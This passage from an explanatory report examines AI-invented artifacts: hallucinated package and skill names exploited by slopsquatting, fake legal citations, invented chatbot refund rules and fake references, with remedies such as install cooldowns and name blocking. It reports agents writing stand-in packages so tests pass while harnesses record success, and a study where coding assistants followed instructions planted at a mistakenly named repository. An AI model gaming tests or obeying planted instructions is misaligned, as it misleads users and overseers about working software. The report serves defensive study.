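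Any agent that ran the command before then would have got an error, but the number of copies kept growing. An agent that follows such a file accepts the name from instructions its user installed rather than inventing it, much as Peter LoDuca accepted Steven Schwartz's cases in *Mata*.

Somebody seems to have corrected the original file later. A March 2026 audit, skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026), describes the file as running jscodeshift and other real tools. The skills.sh directory has counted about 8,800 installs of this skill, so one mistake in a popular skill can reach many agents.

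### Who downloaded the empty package?

The package had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published it, then 12 over the next five days (4, 1, 3, 1 and 3). He attributes the first day's downloads to scanners and mirrors, which copy every new package, and the later 12 to agents following the instructions.

The timing gives this some support. According to npm's 2014 blog post *numeric precision matters*, a mirror usually downloads a version once, on the day it comes out. The name also appeared almost entirely in files written for agents, so if someone was really trying to use the package, it was most likely an agent.

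It is less clear that anyone was trying to use it. npm counts every successful download, including those by robots that analyse packages and by temporary build machines that fetch the same package again each time. Twelve downloads in five days is not far above what some harmless placeholder packages get. npm's *react-17* page shows ten downloads a week five years after the package was published, and the *react-dom-16* page shows two a week.

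Eriksen's other research also shows that steady downloads don't require agents. In *npx Confusion*, he describes claiming 128 package names that documentation and scripts mentioned but nobody had published. The packages had 121,539 downloads in seven months, many of which could have come from programmers and build servers following the documentation. In that article, he treats a total below about 100 downloads as probably all noise, and react-codeshift had about 86 in its first six days.

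Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, a later article from Eriksen's company, Aikido, nevertheless states as fact that agents made the later downloads. Durnas lists several possible causes for another package's steady downloads, including outdated documentation. A comparison package with a meaningless name, like the one Lanyado used, would have helped distinguish agents' downloads from background traffic. The case is good evidence that an invented name can spread through agents' instructions but, without such a comparison, weak evidence that agents acted on it.

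### Why a confirmation prompt helps little

Before npx downloads a package, it normally displays the package's name and the prompt "Ok to proceed? (y)". Eriksen points out that the prompt doesn't show who published the package or when. He admits he would have pressed "y" himself, as "everyone does".

The prompt also can't catch an invented package name that nobody has registered, because npx stops with an error before the prompt appears. Users see the prompt only after somebody has registered the name, and by then the name looks exactly as they expect.

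An agent may never be asked to confirm an installation. According to npm's documentation, npx assumes the answer is yes when it runs without an interactive terminal or detects that it is on a build server. According to *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), many agents also approve installations automatically, and people tend to approve what their own agent recommends. For the second claim, the paper cites a study of whether people write less secure code with AI assistants, which is only indirect evidence.

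An approval prompt prevents only the installations that somebody refuses. Suppose an agent asks to install 1,000 packages, five of them malicious. If the user approves every request, all five run. If the user refuses one of the malicious packages, four still run. To refuse more, the user would have to investigate each publisher, and few people will do that 1,000 times when 995 of the requests are fine.

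*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers relying on human approval increasingly impractical as agents become more autonomous. A fixed limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. For example, npx has an option that prevents downloads, so an agent can run only the tools its user has already installed. npm can also block a package's installation scripts unless the user has approved them. That gives less protection with npx, because npx then runs the package's main command.

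### Agents that search and agents that guess

In July 2026, Spira and colleagues measured how much searching helps a model when a user asks for a project by name. A GitHub address contains an owner and a project name, but people often remember only the project name. The model then has to look up the owner or guess.

Six models without search had to give the addresses of ten trending GitHub projects from 2025. On average, 92.4% of their answers named the wrong owner, compared with 0.9% for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. The models had probably learned the older addresses in training, while most of the recent projects were too new for them. Many of the wrong answers named a real but unrelated owner or left a placeholder. About 27% of all answers for the recent projects named a nonexistent owner whose name an outsider could register.

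Assistants were far more accurate when they searched first. In one test of Cursor's command-line assistant, 93.4% of the addresses were right after a search and 99.1% were wrong without one. The assistant skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address. Searching wasn't randomly assigned, so easier requests could explain some of the gap. But the contrast also held for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, which was always right when it searched and always wrong when it didn't in a separate test of the recent projects. It searched in only 31% of runs, so most of its answers were wrong.

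Small changes in the request affected whether an assistant searched, and no wording worked for every model. Searching also failed about half the time for one project because its name collided with others. Spira and colleagues recommend that the software require a search before any download, instead of leaving the choice to the model.

A wrong address can do more harm to an agent's user than to someone who only reads the page, because the agent may treat text in the project as instructions. Spira and colleagues chose a project for which models often named the wrong owner, registered the wrong address, and planted a project there. They then tested six coding assistants, which fetched the planted project and followed its instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the instructions.

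### Searching the wrong record

Search helps less when it cannot confirm the exact thing the agent needs. Also in July 2026, Yuan and colleagues asked four models and eight agents to recommend skills, the same kind of instruction file that spread react-codeshift. Of the 15,000 requests, 5,000 came from real questions on programming forums and 10,000 from descriptions of real skills. A name counted as invented only if it appeared in neither the skill registries nor a search of GitHub.

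Depending on the system, between 6.5% and 62.0% of the skill names it produced were invented. All but one system could search the web. But the invented names were often ordinary phrases for a task or the names of well-known programs, so a search returned plenty of results without showing whether a skill of that name existed.

Models on their own averaged 36.0% and agents averaged 36.9%, but the two groups used different models. The table compares systems that used the same model.

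| System | Different names given | Invented | Share invented | Requests with no skill named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenClaw | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode | 1,231 | 287 | 23.3% | 92.2% |

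Putting a model inside an agent lowered the share of invented names in one case and raised it in two. Claude Code produced far fewer invented names than Sonnet alone, mainly because it rarely recommended anything.

These rates count each distinct name once, so they don't show how often a user would get an invented one. Suppose a system recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented skills once each. Invented skills make up 10% of its recommendations, but its rate by this measure is 91%, because ten of the 11 distinct names are invented.

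Giving the model real names worked much better than web search. Yuan and colleagues gave four small open models the ten closest matches from an index of real skills and told them to choose only from those. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. But when a suitable skill existed, even the best model named it only 16% of the time, and two models did so less often than before. An agent that installs a real but unsuitable skill won't get an error, and the same can happen with PackMonitor's list of real packages.

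An older comparison had more encouraging results for agents. In *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report from the security company Trend Micro, Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models, then manually ran the ten tasks with the most invented packages through three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex roughly halved the number of invented packages. Cursor, which had extra tools for searching the web and reading current documentation, invented the fewest, but all three agents still invented some.

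Park chose the tasks on which the models had done worst, so a second attempt would probably have looked better even without an agent. A model had written the tasks, and some of them asked for packages that don't exist. In three of the five examples Park prints, the task had requested every missing package. The comparison therefore partly measures whether an agent questions a request for a nonexistent package.

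Researchers could test this more directly by giving agents the same requests that Churilov gave to models without search. They could then count how many nonexistent packages the agents try to install and how many remain in the finished code.

### What agents do after an error

Such a test would need to examine the finished code because an agent can hide a failed installation. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, a student report from Uppsala University, Matter (2026) studied agents that prepare a software project so that its tests can run. Matter built four projects that each needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to get, such as one supposedly on a private server that required a password. The right response was to report that the setup was impossible.

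In the first experiments, the agents tried to install the package and saw the installation fail. In almost every run, they then wrote a stand-in that let the tests pass without doing the real package's job. The two existing systems that Matter studied, Repo2Run and SetupX, recorded most of these runs as successes.

Forbidding stand-ins helped only partly. With the model Qwen3.5 Plus, SetupX made a stand-in during all 16 runs without a rule against them and during 15 of 24 runs with a rule in its prompt. When Matter put the rule in the project's guide for contributors instead, the agent still made a stand-in during 21 of 24 runs. Many agents never opened the guide.

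Matter then built a simpler agent with both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. In 16 runs, neither of the two models tested made a stand-in. In Repo2Run, the same approach worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

The samples are small and the tasks were impossible by design. But an invented package that nobody has registered also makes a task impossible, and the failed installation normally exposes it. A stand-in for the package is less dangerous than malware, but it removes that warning and leaves the user with software that only appears to work. Similarly, when the court in *Mata* asked for copies of the missing decisions, ChatGPT supplied six invented opinions.

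### Filings, refunds and reference lists

A program could also act in the other three cases, though there seem to be no comparable tests of agents that file briefs or pay refunds. An agent with access to a court's electronic filing system could submit a brief as well as draft it. The signer would still be responsible, and speed would matter less than with software because the opponent usually has time to reply. The main danger is that a lawyer might file more briefs and read fewer of them.

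If a chatbot that invents a refund policy can also issue refunds, the company loses money first instead of the customer. If Air Canada's chatbot had been able to pay Jake Moffatt, he would have received his refund without going to a tribunal, and the airline would have had to decide whether to ask for it back. A company whose chatbot can issue refunds therefore has a strong reason to make its payment system check each one against the actual policy.

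Research agents already compile reference lists. When they have access to search, they may invent very few sources, as in Jeong's biomedical test. Adding a reference to a draft does no immediate harm, so an author has time to check it. But an agent can produce a long list much faster than anyone can read the sources.

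## Which remedies carry over from one case to another

A remedy that works against invented court cases may do nothing against invented refund rules. The table shows how well each remedy works in each of the four cases. "Untested" means nobody seems to have published a measurement of the remedy's effect in that case.

| Remedy | Court case | Company policy | Software package | Scholarly reference |
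|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that abstain or retrieve | Partly works: newer models make fewer legal errors, but many claims still fail | Untested: companies don't publish their chatbots' error rates | Partly works: filters and retraining removed most invented names in small models | Partly works: search makes invented references much rarer |
| Existence checks | Works, though a missing case may only be missing from the database | Fails: the linked page can be real and contradict the answer | Works until someone registers the name | Works if a person examines the flags |
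| Support checks | Works, but someone must read the decision | Untested: only the company can compare every answer with its rules | Untested: the equivalent is inspecting the code, and no checker has proved reliable at it | Works, but reading is slow and automatic judges make mistakes |
| Checks on who published it and when | Works: the docket shows the court and the date | Fails: the company is behind both the rule and the chatbot's answer | Partly works: a delay stops malware that someone finds quickly | Works: comparing authors and journals catches fakes with real titles |
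| Reserving or blocking invented names | Not needed: only a court can issue a decision | Partly works: the clinic in Hamm filtered out a false title, but only after a complaint | Partly works: registries block some names but can't foresee them all | Untested: Topaz's team has proposed a database of known fakes |
| Penalties | Untested: nobody has compared filings before and after a sanction | Untested: courts have ruled on too few cases | Untested: registries close accounts, but new ones cost little | Untested: arXiv announced its suspensions only in May 2026 |
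| Deployer liability | Untested: courts have penalised the lawyers instead | Works as compensation for customers who sue; its effect on errors is untested | Untested: no known ruling | Untested: no known ruling |
| Human approval | Works if the signer looks up the cases, which some don't | Untested: staff could approve refunds before the chatbot promises them | Mostly fails: the prompt shows a plausible name and little else | Often fails: reviewers and editors miss many fakes |

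Human approval works much better in some cases than in others because a lawyer can read a cited decision before approving a brief, while a programmer approving an npx download sees little more than the package's name.

A safer default can help more than another prompt. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (June 2026) announced that npm's next major version would stop running packages' installation scripts unless a project explicitly allowed them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reported that 94.4% of the newly found malicious packages it analysed on PyPI attacked during installation. If malware on npm behaves similarly, the new default should stop much of it from running during installation. Attackers can respond by hiding the code in the part of the package that runs later.

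### Checking a package's age and publisher

An existence check no longer catches an invented package name once an attacker registers it, but the package's recent upload date is then a warning sign. Several installers can therefore refuse recent uploads, a practice known as a cooldown. The installer fetches a package's versions and their upload times, ignores any version below a minimum age, and picks the newest of the rest.

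Suppose the minimum age is seven days. If a package has one version from 40 days ago and another from two days ago, the programmer gets the older one. If an attacker registered the name two days ago, there is no older version, so an installer that applies the minimum age strictly will fail, as it would have before the attacker registered the name.

Developers introduced these delays mainly to stop a different attack, in which someone takes over a popular package and uploads a malicious update. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks William Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week. When attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript package with more than 100 million weekly downloads, the malicious versions were discovered in about three hours. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) concludes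 that even a 12-hour delay would have blocked them.

A slopsquatted package has far fewer users to notice a problem, so a seven-day delay may not be enough. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign in which more than 250 new accounts published 1,525 projects. Administrators learned of it on July 8, 2025, from a user who said that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a nonexistent project. By then 1,451 of the projects were about a week old or older, so the delay would no longer have blocked them. However, the projects contained no code, and scanners might have found real malware sooner.

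Protection also depends on default settings. According to JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, recent versions of Yarn and pnpm, two alternatives to npm's installer, wait about a day before installing newly published packages unless the user changes the setting. npm has offered a delay since February 2026, but it is off by default. pip, the standard installer for PyPI, offers one as an option.

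GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project already uses, now waits three days by default before proposing one. The delay doesn't help when a programmer or agent installs a package under an invented name for the first time, because Dependabot plays no part in that installation. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned on the delay in the ten months when it was still optional. They studied who used the delay and how, and left its effectiveness to later research. Nobody seems to have measured how many slopsquatted packages a delay stops.

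An old package can be malicious too. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* also objects that waiting is unfair, because people who wait rely on others to go first. It proposes that registries instead hold every new release in a queue for a few days. The queue would protect people who never change their settings and give security companies time to scan packages, but the registry would need a way to let urgent fixes through.

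Checking the publisher works best when the user already knows who the publisher should be. PyPI lets maintainers attach a signed attestation that ties a package to the place where it was built, which can confirm that the package came from a particular company's project. But an attacker can also sign a package from their own project, and many legitimate packages have no attestation. For an unfamiliar name, having or lacking an attestation is therefore weak evidence of whether the package is legitimate.

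On npm, a prefix reserved for one organisation gives stronger protection. Churilov's five models had 16 invented npm names in common. Four of these began with the prefix of Ember, a web-development project, so no outsider could publish packages under those names.

### Reserving and blocking names

A registry can block a name so that nobody can register it, or someone can reserve the name by publishing a harmless package. If the name is blocked, the installation still fails and the programmer learns that the name is wrong, but reserving it lets the installation succeed. A simple lookup then finds the package, and the mistake can spread, as it did when Lanyado's empty package ended up in Alibaba's instructions.

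PyPI's list of prohibited names and its spelling rules already covered well over half of the Python names Churilov reported to it. npm puts placeholders on names that have carried malware and rejects some new names that are too similar to existing ones.

Eriksen ran into npm's similarity rule while reserving unclaimed names. He points out that the rule can't block an invented name that resembles nothing on the registry. It may also miss some close matches, since five of the 12 npm names on Churilov's list that outsiders could register differ by only one character from a registered package.

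Volunteers have tried reserving package names themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a discussion on a Python forum, one of them describes doing this for PyPI names that begin with "mcp-", a common prefix for software that connects models to other tools. Another participant replied that mass reservation breaks PyPI's rules and that administrators could prohibit the names instead. A second objection was that honest developers would have to ask the volunteers for any name they wanted. Both are good reasons to leave protecting these names to the registry, which can also reverse a mistake.

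No registry could sensibly block every invented name. The models in the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues produced 205,474 different ones, and some would suit legitimate future projects. Blocking a shorter list could still prevent much of the harm, because people request a few names far more often than the rest. Three of the 128 names that Eriksen reserved received 79% of the downloads. Those names came from documentation and scripts, so the figure may differ for names that models invent. Registries could choose which names to block by checking their own logs for the missing names people request most.

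### One policy text that the chatbot must quote

A customer can't use any of these checks on a refund rule. The nearest equivalent is for the company to publish one official text of each rule and make the chatbot quote and link to it. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design that research tools can use for references, and a company could adapt it:

1. The company divides its published rules into passages and gives each an identifier.
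2. When a customer asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and passes them to the model with their identifiers.
3. The model writes only the identifier of the passage that answers the question.
4. An ordinary program checks that the identifier belongs to one of those passages, then inserts the passage word for word with a link.

If the chatbot finds no policy passage to quote, it hands the customer to a member of staff. With this design, Cursor's support bot could not have presented its invented one-device rule as a quotation, because no policy passage contained it. Air Canada's chatbot would have shown Moffatt the sentence saying that the airline did not give refunds after the trip. The quotation matters more than the link to the policy, because few people open links.

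Tay says the method works for research tools because they search a fixed, known collection. A company's rules are a much smaller collection, so the method should suit them well. But the program can't check whether the model chose the right passage, and the model could still add a misleading sentence around the quotation. A strict version would let the model write nothing about the rule except the identifier, but its answers would be stiffer. Nobody seems to have published a test of this design on a support chatbot.

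### Correction, retraction and removal

When prevention fails, the damage is easier to repair if the people who relied on the invented artifact can be identified. A court knows the parties to a case, and a company can search its chat records. A journal usually doesn't know who has read a paper, and a registry's download count doesn't show whose computers have the package.

By the time of the Lancet audit in February 2026, publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers (1.6%). Some papers were only weeks old, and publishers may not have known about the fakes, so they may have acted on more since. No newer figure seems to be available.

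Publishers can be slow to correct a paper even when they know about a problem with its references. In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal published a paper with five references that don't seem to exist, including a *Nature* article attributed to Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that the publisher flagged the paper that month and that its last author was the journal's editor-in-chief. The journal still had not updated the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

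Taylor & Francis acted faster on an editorial about academic freedom that one of its education journals published in May 2026. It retracted the editorial within about six months, after the journal's editors, who wrote it, could not explain its fake references (Retraction Watch, *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*, 2026).

A retraction notice reaches people who return to the publisher's page, but it may miss those who have downloaded the paper or copied a reference from it. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz and colleagues also want the indexes that list articles to carry warnings, so that the warning appears alongside the reference. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to scholars about false citations of their work. Such messages inform the supposed authors, who might otherwise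 never find out, but they don't reach readers.

A corrected court order reaches the parties almost at once, but it can leave a confusing record. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate cited a nonexistent case in an order pausing a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, he replaced the order with a backdated version and removed the original from the public docket. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state asked for both versions to stay on the docket. According to The Washington Times (2025), Wingate and Judge Julien Neals, who had withdrawn a flawed decision of his own, told Senator Grassley that leaving the flawed versions up would be wrong.

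The state's request seems the better practice. Once a court deletes a real order, anyone who looks up a reference to it may conclude that a model invented it. A clear notice of withdrawal on the original, much like the watermark Castel put on *Varghese*, avoids this. Replacing the order did not end the Mississippi dispute. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court threw out a later injunction by Wingate in the same case and moved the case to another judge.

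Cursor said publicly on Reddit that the login rule was false, which reached people following the discussion but could easily have missed customers who had already cancelled and stopped reading. Because the bot had sent the rule by email, the company could search its own messages and write to everyone who had received it, which no journal can do for its readers.

Removing a malicious package from the registry stops new downloads there but doesn't clean computers that already have it. Copies can also survive on mirrors of the registry. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors of PyPI. Four Chinese mirrors each held more than 1,000, while two others held only a few, so mirrors can evidently do much better at deleting what PyPI has removed.

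The names also survive in models. The models Churilov tested still suggested at least 23 package names with a malware history, and another 15 npm names whose packages had been unpublished, mostly before his test. If nobody blocks such a name, removing the package leaves the name open to registration again, as it was before the attacker registered it.

### A general rule for choosing the record

These cases suggest checking an artifact against a record that the model did not write and that an attacker cannot easily add to. This works well for court cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm *Varghese*, a case it had invented, when he could have checked independently in the docket of the court named on it. But court records now contain some text that models wrote, including Wingate's first order, so a lawyer who confirms that an order exists must still look up each case it cites.

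For scholarly references, the rule separates good databases from bad ones. Tay examined a nonexistent paper that had a Google Scholar entry with 43 citations. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT, it returned an answer that the paper existed, with an article that had cited it. The indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar seem to show only references that match a work they hold. Some citations of the nonexistent paper are dated before ChatGPT's release, so careless people may have started the error. The rule should therefore exclude records that anyone can easily add to, including by mistake.

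Package registries fail the second half of the rule. PyPI reports that it now checks the reputation of the email addresses people register with, which makes mass registration harder. But in the 2025 campaign someone created 207 accounts in four hours, and a slopsquatter needs only one. A web search can fail the first half, as it would have for *react-codeshift*, which appeared on GitHub in copies of a model-written file.

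A programmer can do better by checking the name in the library's official documentation, which outsiders can't normally edit. Hugging Face's installation page, for example, gives the correct package for its command-line tool. But documentation can also be wrong, and Eriksen began reserving names after he found that a database tool's documentation included a command to run a package nobody had published. A package that passes the rule can still be the wrong one, so a company with a lot to lose might install only from a list its own staff have reviewed.

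A company's published policy meets both halves of the rule if people wrote it and something checks the chatbot's answer against it. The clinic in Hamm said its website was accurate, but its chatbot still contradicted the site. Customers gain less from the rule because they can't tell which of a company's statements is official. A screenshot of the chatbot's answer, like the one Moffatt kept, may help them more than searching the website again.
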